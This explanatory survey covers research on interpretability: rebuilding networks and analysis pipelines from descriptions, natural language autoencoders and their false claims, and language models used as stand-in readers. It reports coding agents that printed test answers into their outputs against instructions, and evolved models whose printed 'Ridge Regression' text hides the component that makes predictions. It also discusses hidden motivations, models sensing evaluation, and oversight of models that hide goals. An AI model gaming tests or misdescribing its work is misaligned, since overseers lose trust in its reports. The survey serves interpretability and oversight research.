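Opus 5.5 wrote the networks for the 17 tasks, audited them, described the best ones and rebuilt them. A language model may write descriptions that suit its own way of reading, so a different reader might do worse with them. *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the reader matters. One language model turned an arithmetic expression into a word problem, and another had to recover the expression from the text alone. The study tested every pairing of 16 models on 2,450 expressions.

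When OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the problems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 92.9% of the expressions, GPT-5 itself recovered 91.3%, and the smallest model in the study recovered 1.9%. All the models read the same texts, so these differences came from the readers alone. The best pair consisted of two different models, and GPT-5 gained no special advantage from reading its own writing, which is somewhat reassuring. Having another company's model rebuild the networks would be an easy way to check whether the same holds for descriptions of networks.

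A human reader differs from a language model much more than another language model does. Neither the paper by Mehta and colleagues nor its appendix reports a test with people. The researchers inspected models themselves, but they didn't ask anyone to rebuild a network from a description, predict its outputs or find a fault in it. They showed that a capable language model can use 200 words to recover much of what is distinctive about these networks. No one has yet tested whether the descriptions make the networks interpretable by the human-centred definition, and few people could probably use the description for the greatest common divisor.

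### Why the result doesn't carry over to trained networks

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied networks that language models had written to play simple video games. One of them, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, plays Breakout, in which a paddle has to keep a ball in the air. Two language models each translated its weights into ordinary Python without running the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They could do this because the network was essentially a program already. Only 4% of its weights were nonzero, and its decision units acted as on/off switches.

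For many tasks nobody knows a program that a network could imitate. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its networks scored about 50%, while a trained network of the same size scored 97%. Even comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82%. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) similarly describes networks that language models wrote for unpublished games as "programs in network form". Training the same architectures from scratch failed, which suggests that written and trained networks solve problems in different ways.

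Describing a trained network is also much harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 all the weights of small trained image networks but didn't let it run them. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of pictures of animals and vehicles, for networks trained on it, but gave the same answer for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed changed the order of a network's outputs, Opus 5.5 still found which outputs belonged together, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it relied on the usual order. These were mostly single runs, and a describer that could run the network might do better. Still, a rebuild test needs a description to start from, and Opus 5.5, which described the hand-written networks so successfully, so far can't reliably write one for a trained network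 from its weights.

### An astronomy pipeline rebuilt from its methods section

Scientists have long written methods sections so that others can rebuild their work. In *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, Lin and Sie (2026) tested whether language models could rebuild an analysis pipeline from this kind of description. The pipeline estimates the full spectrum of icy bodies beyond Neptune from a few brightness measurements. It treats each spectrum as a mixture of nine basic shapes, learns which mixtures occur in real objects, and predicts the mixture for a new object. It then draws 1,000 possible spectra to show how uncertain the estimate is.

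Three language models from different companies received first only the paper's title, then also the abstract, and finally also the methods section. Lin and Sie scored their programs from 0 (invalid) to 3 (scientifically sound, with realistic uncertainty). All three models scored the same at each stage:

- With the title alone they scored 0, because they chose generic statistical methods that gave physically meaningless results.
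- With the abstract they scored 1. They found the idea of basic shapes but allowed mixtures that no real object has.
- With the methods section they scored 2. They recovered the whole framework and estimated the average spectrum well, but their error ranges were too narrow.

The title stage works as a control rebuild, and here that rebuild failed. The study was also unpublished at the time, so the models couldn't have remembered the pipeline. The gain is therefore much clearer than on Mehta and colleagues' algorithmic tasks.

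At the last stage, the models lacked knowledge that the astronomers had used but not written down. Errors in the amounts of the nine shapes are related, so the original pipeline draws the amounts together, using a statistical tool called a Gaussian copula. Most of the rebuilt programs drew each amount separately. This is like inventing people by drawing heights and weights at random from two separate lists. Each number would be realistic, but some people would be two metres tall and weigh 40 kilograms. Comparing only the average spectra would not have revealed the problem.

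The description also left out the reason for one choice of method. The pipeline estimates which mixtures are plausible directly from the known objects, instead of assuming that they form a few bell-shaped clusters, because there are too few objects to justify that assumption. The models used the right method once the text named it, but a reader who doesn't know the reason can copy the pipeline without knowing when to change it.

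Lin and Sie studied only one pipeline, which came from a study Lin had led, and they graded the programs themselves. The failed rebuilds were still useful because all three models left out the copula, which pointed to a gap in the text. The team that built the pipeline added the copula to its paper before publication. But adding a sentence may not always be enough. When Lin and Sie asked for 200 more versions and explicitly required the copula, some models included it and others largely ignored it.

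## Rebuilding a model's internal states from text

Opus 5.5 couldn't reliably describe a trained network from its weights. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has a smaller task. It describes a single activation in words, then rebuilds the activation from that description. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in May 2026 and have used it to examine Claude models before release. The descriptions are mostly readable English and every rebuilt activation gets a score, so an NLA might seem to satisfy both definitions of interpretability.

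### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of the language model they want to study. One copy stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second becomes the *verbalizer*, which describes an activation in words. The third becomes the *reconstructor*, which rebuilds the activation and sees nothing but those words. A round trip has four steps:

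1. The unchanged model reads a passage. At one word, the researchers record the activation $h$ at a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
2. A language model converts each word of its input into a list of numbers before doing anything else. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the researchers put a scaled copy of $h$ where the numbers for one word of the prompt would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text.
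3. The reconstructor reads the text and produces its own version of the activation, $\hat h$.
4. Training adjusts both models to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$.

"Closer" means a smaller squared distance, averaged over many activations and texts:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2
$$

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$
\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}
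$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of all the activations. Suppose guessing $\bar h$ every time gives an average squared error of 0.80 and the NLA's error is 0.24. The FVE is then $1 - 0.24/0.80 = 0.7$. Guessing the average requires no text, so it serves as the control rebuild. The FVE is the share of the control's error that the text removes.

Training can't begin with plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" there. These summaries are guesses, since Claude was given only the passages, not the activations. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.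 This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several texts about the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the texts that led to smaller errors, while the reconstructor learns from the same texts. This raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

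The loss does not measure what the text means, so a false text can get the best possible score, and so can a code like the 103 unrelated words that store a whole table. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The penalty for drifting from the style of the summaries helps keep the text readable, but the verbalizer can write false sentences in that style as easily as true ones.

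### Evidence that the texts carry real information

The texts are much better than the objective requires. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they knew what information an activation ought to contain, such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from the conversation. Scores on these tests rose during training for NLAs of three Claude models. Some gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so most of its ability on that test came from the warm start. A language model that read the original passage would probably do well on all five tests, so they show that the texts contain the information but not that an NLA is needed to get it.

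The researchers also looked for private codes by rewriting the texts before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the texts, translating them into French and shuffling their snippets each lowered the FVE only slightly, and these drops didn't grow during training. Condensing a text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, as expected, because a summary leaves things out.

The most interesting evidence comes from editing the NLA's text. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two rebuilt activations and added it to the model's real activation. The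 model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though some of its lines were odd.

That edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit contained no numbers. A user asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it in a random direction. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

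NLAs have also helped generate leads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% with other tools.

### Invented details and worsening prose

Many specific claims in the texts are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's text named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about details were. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing steadily declined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and giving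 more weight to claims that recur in the texts for neighbouring words.

They also deleted single claims and measured how much worse the rebuild became. Deleting a true claim worsened the rebuild more, on average, than deleting a false one. Training should therefore tend to replace false claims with true ones, but the rate of false claims didn't fall. The effect was also too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true.

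In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a worse pattern in smaller open models. They trained NLAs for three of these models with the same recipe and had a language model compare each claim with the passage. As the FVE rose, so did the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects. The FVE therefore can't serve as a measure of truth, though this result doesn't prove that better rebuilding causes more invention, since any two things that grow during training will be correlated.

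Their check of four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models shows that a text can contain many false claims and still be informative. Between 76% and 93% of the checkable claims were unsupported or contradicted by the passage. Yet a language model that read only these texts picked the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In an example from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader can tell from them that the passage was about to give, or had just given, somebody's real name.

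### Rebuilding from deliberate falsehoods

If false claims can carry information, an NLA might be able to rebuild activations from texts that are almost entirely false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points to a replication on Qwen2.5-7B that came close to this. The researchers who ran it trained one NLA normally. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start descriptions false. For example, when describing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

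A claim counted as plausible if it fitted the passage the model was reading. This is weaker than faithfulness, because a claim can fit the passage without correctly describing what the model computes.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

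Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE but barely changed the gap in plausibility. It even made the normal NLA less plausible than it was after the warm start.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true fragments may be enough to rebuild the internal state. Even when Claude made up everything else, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word matters a great deal for predicting the next one. In a side experiment, an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false statements may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to make one kind of false statement about cookery and another about law, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the kind of false statement.

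In another of their experiments, every warm-start description included an added sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It took up space in a text of limited length and was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor. Reinforcement learning removes such text, but it doesn't push the verbalizer to drop a false statement that helps the reconstructor.

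These results come from one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Larger NLAs may behave better. The one for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims than either of these, although its FVE was only 0.61. This is another case in which the NLA with the higher FVE was less accurate.

### Details that squared error can't reward

In September 2026 Lek and colleagues proved that the score also fails to reflect some true information. With squared error, the best guess about an uncertain quantity is its average, so a detail that doesn't change the average can't improve the guess.

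To see this in the simplest case, suppose an activation is a single number. Half of all activations are 0, a quarter are −1 and a quarter are +1. A reconstructor with no text should guess 0, and its average squared error is

$$
\tfrac12 \cdot 0^2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1^2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1^2 = 0.5
$$

If the text states whether the activation belongs to the group at 0 or to the group at −1 and +1, the reconstructor should still guess 0, because both groups average 0. Its error is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. The average error is still 0.5, so the text gives information about the activation without reducing the error.

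This example fits ordinary squared error but not the loss that NLAs use. They scale every activation to length 1, so the value 0 can't occur, and the rebuilt activation $u$ also has length 1. Lek and colleagues show that the smallest possible average error for a given text is then

$$
\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - u \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert
$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that the text could be about. They use four equally likely arrows of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. Without any text, a reconstructor that guesses "right" has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. A text that says the arrow is horizontal rules out up and down. The errors for "right" are now 0 and 4, and the average is still 2. The formula agrees, since the arrows cancel out in both cases and $\lVert \mu \rVert = 0$. So the blind spot survives the change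 of loss, although the example with the zeros doesn't.

The proof assumes a reconstructor that always makes the best possible guess, and its examples are designed to cancel out exactly, which real activations will rarely do. It doesn't establish how much true detail goes unrewarded in practice, which would have to be measured. It also doesn't explain why verbalizers produce false details, only why some accurate ones go unrewarded.

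In the paper's proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor gets both the text and a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, and it has to remove the noise. Suppose the true arrow points right, to $(1, 0)$, and after rescaling the noisy copy lies at $(0.55, 0.5)$. That point is almost as close to the upward arrow, $(0, 1)$, so the copy alone doesn't show which arrow is correct, and the word "horizontal" helps a lot. Summed over all noise levels, the word's contribution to the expected reward is about one bit, which is all the information it contains. Very light noise would make the text unnecessary, and complete noise would bring back the old blind spot, so most of the useful signal comes from levels in between.

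| Model and method | Accuracy on questions about the passage | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
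| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The accuracy column shows how well a language model answered questions about the passage from the text alone. Flow-NLA kept this accuracy almost unchanged and reduced invention and bad writing on all three models. On two of them, it was slightly worse at helping a reader predict whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Most claims were still wrong because the new reward, like the standard one, depends on how well the internal state can be rebuilt from the text, not on whether the text is true. Flow-NLA improves the text mainly by avoiding the damage that standard training does after the warm start.

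### Identifying a state and describing it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that no improvement in the score would solve the underlying problem. A successful rebuild shows that the text identifies an activation, but not that it describes what the activation does. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect's coat well enough for the police to find him in a crowd and still be wrong about what he did.

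Their main example is an explanation with two clauses: the state becomes active on apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and its role is to help the model break bad news gently. The first clause may contain all the information the reconstructor needs. If so, someone could delete the second clause, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little or no loss of accuracy in the reconstruction. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, it gets credit for moving $\hat h$ closer to $h$, whatever the reason.

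They contrast this with tests that intervene in the model. In earlier work at Anthropic, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found internal features that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the original features had played some other part, the swap would probably not have produced that answer. As descriptions of the model's internal state, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the second explains how the model got from the question to the answer. The two would still score equally if the reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas.

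An obvious reply is that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the steering experiments did change the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out states that affect the output, but they point out that the edit may work like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The result then shows that some state is causally connected to the choice of number, but not whether that state is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

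The same doubt applies to one of the main uses of NLAs. In a coding safety test, Anthropic found texts suggesting that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of cases, although Claude never said so. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. When researchers made test prompts more realistic, the texts tended to mention testing less. These results would also appear if the activation only encoded that a prompt sounded artificial and the verbalizer described this as suspicion. Researchers can check such descriptions by other means for ordinary behaviour, but they may have no independent check for a model that hides its goals, which is when they most want to rely on the NLA.

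The argument shows that a high score can't guarantee a true description, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are usually false. The reconstructor begins as a language model that understands English, so a wrong account of an activation's purpose will often lead it to produce a different activation and score worse. Training therefore favours true descriptions somewhat. In the false start, reinforcement learning raised the plausible share only from 0.08% to 0.7%, which suggests that this effect is weak, at least for claims about the passage.

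Šekrst and Geld would keep NLAs, but they propose that developers test a sample of the descriptive clauses by intervening in the model. They also want developers to print identifying and descriptive clauses in separate fields and mark untested descriptions as hypotheses. Finally, they propose that developers report how often the checkable claims are false and assume that the uncheckable ones are at least as unreliable.

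### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Denamganaï reaches a similar conclusion through research on *emergent communication*, which studies the languages that artificial agents invent when they have to cooperate. Two agents that train together can settle on any convention that works for them. Suppose a verbalizer writes "copyright" wherever it would have written "trademark", and vice versa, and its reconstructor swaps the words back before reading. The rebuilt activations don't change, so neither do the reconstruction scores, but a person reading the text will now believe the wrong thing. The proof covers any consistent relabelling of texts, so we can't tell from an FVE, however high, what an outside reader will learn.

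That result is about possible NLAs, and training might never produce such a swap. So Denamganaï also tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on about 95 real conversations each. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or the user's request, and then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims. Another language model, standing in for a human reader, saw the NLA's text but not the conversation and had to pick the true account.

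The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Since the wording of an account can give it away, the control runs the same test with the NLA's text for a different conversation. For Qwen, the reader scored 0.615 with the right text and 0.563 with the wrong one. The right text therefore closed

$$
\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%
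$$

of the distance to a perfect score. For Gemma the figure was about 25%. A reader who saw the conversation itself closed 92% to 100%, so the task wasn't too hard. But when the wrong accounts came from other conversations altogether, the reader of Qwen's NLA texts scored 0.857. The texts were good at showing which conversation an activation came from and poor at showing which of several similar statements about it was true.

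Private conventions between the verbalizer and its reconstructor don't seem to be the cause. The reconstructor from Gemma's NLA had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, but it used that verbalizer's texts to pick out the true accounts at least as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Some of the details may also have been lost before the verbalizer wrote its text, because each text described a single activation near the end of a conversation. A simple formula fitted directly to the activations did little better than the readers of the texts.

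That explanation doesn't apply to another of the experiments. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's opinion, and Denamganaï reran each question without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. Whether it had could be detected from the activation with a simple formula. But the NLA's texts never mentioned the hint, and their readers closed at most 8% of the gap to a perfect score. An NLA would be most valuable for revealing facts about a model's workings that nobody can learn from the conversation, such as whether a hint caused an answer.

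### Training the model to be readable

Flow-NLA changes how developers train the NLA. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, argues that they should change the model under study instead. The argument starts from an audit of the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, in which Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measured whether the rebuild got worse. It clearly did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test isn't very sensitive, since in a control it detected only 28% of topics known to be in the activation. But even if it missed specific facts at the same rate, the true share would be under 10%.

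Dingeto also found the private codes that Anthropic had looked for without success, but in an artificial setting. The model read short stories or marketplace reports built from templates, and the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the rebuild came to depend on some false wording. With a separately trained reconstructor, this dependence largely disappeared, while the dependence on true wording remained. The result shows that codes can arise without anyone rewarding secrecy, but they may be much less likely in a large NLA that starts from fluent English, because this setting was tiny and its texts were formulaic.

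The proposed remedy is RECAP, short for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". While the model trains, small linear formulas try to read chosen facts from one of its activations, for example whether a particular word occurred recently. The model is penalised when they fail:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}
$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting text, and $w$ is the weight given to the readability of the chosen facts. In the artificial setting, new NLAs trained on such a model stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

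On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, the gains were smaller. Of the words that a new NLA listed as being in the passage, 44% were, compared with 6% for the same model without RECAP. A separate linear formula, fitted afterwards to the activations, did better. Given one true and one false claim by the verbalizer, it scored the true one higher 96.5% of the time with RECAP and 82.3% without. When an adversary replaced true words with false ones, choosing the swaps that lowered the reconstruction score least, the formula still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it. For 64 chosen words, the increase in ordinary prediction error was too small to distinguish from zero, but for 512 words it was clearly measurable.

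RECAP covers only the facts that developers choose in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires further training. Its effect fades within a few hundred steps of later training without the extra penalty. The formula was also more reliable than the verbalizer's prose, so RECAP works best for people willing to check specific claims instead of reading explanations. Altering the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed Pythia's behavior, so RECAP can confirm that a model has stored a fact, but the model may not be using it.

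## Language models as readers in place of people

In Denamganaï's experiment, a language model had to pick out the true account from an NLA's text. Using a language model as the reader is now common. An *LLM simulator* is a language model that takes a person's place in a test of explanations by reading an explanation and predicting what the explained model will do. Researchers use simulators because they are fast and cheap, and because a program searching for better explanations can call a simulator thousands of times.

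A simulator's score is evidence about people only under three conditions. The simulator has to take its answers from the explanation, or the score will be the same whatever the explanation contains. It must not use knowledge that the intended readers lack, or it will understand explanations that they can't. It also has to fail on explanations that people can't understand, or a researcher who picks the highest-scoring explanation may pick one that only a machine can use.

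### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI established the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They wanted to describe what every unit, or neuron, in the small language model GPT-2 XL responds to. There are 307,200 of them, far too many for people to inspect, so GPT-4 served as both describer and reader:

1. GPT-4 sees passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
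2. A simulator, also GPT-4, sees only this description and some new passages. It predicts the neuron's activation at each word on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

In this small rebuild test, a language model tries to recover one neuron's behaviour from a one-sentence description. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

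GPT-4 could in principle have described neurons in a code that only it understands. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that Bills and colleagues checked for this by confirming that people prefer high-scoring descriptions. They also note that simulators improved with size but had not reached human performance. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models to describe and simulate neurons, so that they don't share a misunderstanding, and choosing a simulator that predicts as a person would.

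Even a high score doesn't guarantee a correct description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found high error rates in the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident in. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

One reason is that descriptions that are too broad can still score well, as the research group EleutherAI points out. Its example is a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 words of test text contain two cases of "don't stop", two of "won't stop" and one of "bus stop", which doesn't activate the feature. The description "the word *stop*" wrongly includes "bus stop" but scores 0.89. The description "*stop* after *don't*" includes no wrong cases but misses half the right ones,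 and scores 0.70. If the text contained four cases of "bus stop" instead of one, the broad description would score 0.69. Test passages that strongly activate a feature tend to contain few near misses like "bus stop".

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a direct test of whether a simulator uses the description. On 400 of the GPT-2 neurons, a newer scorer called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.197, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that each neuron had the wrong one, Jev's correlation fell to 0.017, which shows that it depends heavily on the text. The overall score combines two skills, however, and most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 came from telling which passages would activate a neuron. Only about a quarter came from telling which words within a passage would.

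The basic method has changed little since 2023. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses the 0-to-10 scale and the correlation, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator. It attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the pipeline.

### Models designed for agents to read

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat the language model as the intended reader rather than a substitute for a human one. They argue that agents are taking over much of data analysis, while the tools these agents use still produce graphs and summaries designed for people. So the researchers had coding agents invent statistical models that other agents could read. Each statistical model predicts a number from the columns of a table and must print a text description of itself.

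In each run, Claude Code or Codex repeatedly rewrote a single Python file. After every change, software measured how well the new model predicted on 65 datasets and how many questions GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, could answer about it from its printed text alone. Language models received about 38,000 such questions across the runs. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 600 hours to answer them.

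For each question, the software made artificial data from a known formula and fitted the model to them. If the formula was $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise, a linear model might print

$$
y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01
$$

GPT-4o might then have to predict $y$ when $x_0$ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The right answer is 5.97, and the software accepted answers close enough to it. Other questions asked which input mattered most, how changing an input would affect the prediction, where a threshold was, or which input would produce a given prediction.

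The score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. Of the 200 questions, the agents worked with 43 during development, and the researchers held out the other 157 to check the results. On the held-out questions, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69, while TabPFN, a neural network that predicted better than any other standard model, scored 0.17. An evolved model called HingeEBM scored 0.71 and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, with an average rank of 0.19 compared with 0.16 (lower is better). None of the 16 standard models combined a high score with such good predictions.

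GPT-4o struggled with some models that people can read. It failed to find the input that would give a linear equation a certain value, a problem a person could have solved with school algebra. It also did badly with the explainable boosting machine, which belongs to the same family as the pneumonia model in whose graphs people found the asthma fault. People read such a model as a set of graphs, but its printed text is complex and grows with the data. The boosting machine scored 0.49 in one comparison, and its score fell to about zero when the newer GPT-5.4 answered the development questions instead. A hospital that chose models by this score would reject the kind of model that people are best known for having debugged successfully.

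Singh and colleagues tested whether the evolved models were useful in practice by giving ten of them to four agents. The agents had to answer research questions on the 13 datasets in the BLADE benchmark. GPT-4o graded each analysis from 1 to 10 by comparing it with one by human experts.

| Agent and its language model | Standard tools | With the evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
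| Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

Directing the Copilot and Codex agents to existing packages of interpretable models instead of the evolved ones changed their grades by less than 4%, so a reminder to use interpretable models can't explain the gains. The evolved models also came with a usage guide, which may have helped. GPT-4o was the reader during development and the judge at the end, so the grades may partly reflect its preferences. The strongest agent gained the least, though it also had the least room to improve.

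### Printing the answers

The coding agents were told not to write out the answers to the test questions, but the printed text of several evolved models included answers to development questions, most often in the runs where Codex worked at its highest effort setting. These models scored much lower on the held-out questions, which revealed the cheating. After the researchers excluded the suspicious models, development and held-out scores correlated at 0.65. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the excluded models were the ones whose scores differed most.

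Singh and colleagues suggest that future agents should be able to run the questions without seeing them. This would stop the agents from copying answers. But in several of the best models, the printed equation is not the function that makes the predictions. This problem is more serious, and hiding the questions would not prevent it. The held-out questions did not detect it either.

HingeEBM first fits a function made of straight pieces, so that the effect of an input can change slope. If this leaves enough variation unexplained, it fits an explainable boosting machine to the errors and adds the result. The printed text omits the boosting machine and merges the straight pieces into one slope for each input. It is also headed "Ridge Regression", the name of a simpler method that HingeEBM doesn't use.

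The paper demonstrates this on data in which $y$ rises by 1.5 for each unit of $x_2$ when $x_2$ is positive, but by only 0.3 when it is negative. HingeEBM prints

$$
y = 1.9688x_0 + 0.5194x_1 + 1.5351x_2 - 0.1190
$$

A reader would conclude that raising $x_2$ from −2 to −1 raises the prediction by about 1.54. The real increase should be about 0.3, because the hidden part of the model captures the change in slope. Nothing in the printed text indicates this fivefold error.

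At least four of the ten models that Singh and colleagues highlight make predictions using a component that the models' printed text leaves out. Coding agents arrived at this design independently in several runs, which is unsurprising because simple text improved the score, while complex predictors did better on the datasets. HingeEBM probably still did well on the questions because many of them used data simple enough for the printed equation to be nearly right.

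Simplifying a model isn't a fault in itself. LIME does it too, but its users know they are reading an approximation. Singh and colleagues could measure how misleading the text is by comparing the printed equation's predictions on ordinary data with the model's. This would also be a rebuild test, and it wouldn't need a language model.

A stricter reader may discourage the design. GPT-5.4 declined to answer more often when the text lacked the information, and HingeEBM passed only half of the development questions when GPT-5.4 was the reader. When GPT-5.4 scored the models throughout a run, the coding agent shifted towards linear models and compact trees, the best of which scored 0.73, only slightly above ordinary linear regression.

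### Predicting a classifier without reading its explanation

A simulator needs a description to predict an arbitrary neuron, because nobody can guess what such a neuron responds to. But many explanations are of models that do familiar tasks, which a language model can often do without the explanation.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with text classifiers. One classifies short biographies by occupation, such as dentist, physician or surgeon. A simulator receives a description of the task, usually with some of the classifier's past decisions and explanations of them, and predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts. The classifier gets half of these new texts wrong.

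In one version of the test, the simulator received only the task description and the names of the classes. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5, because it would match the classifier only where the classifier was right. To reach 0.7, it must also have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors:

$$
0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7
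$$

Texts that mislead one language model presumably often mislead another in the same way.

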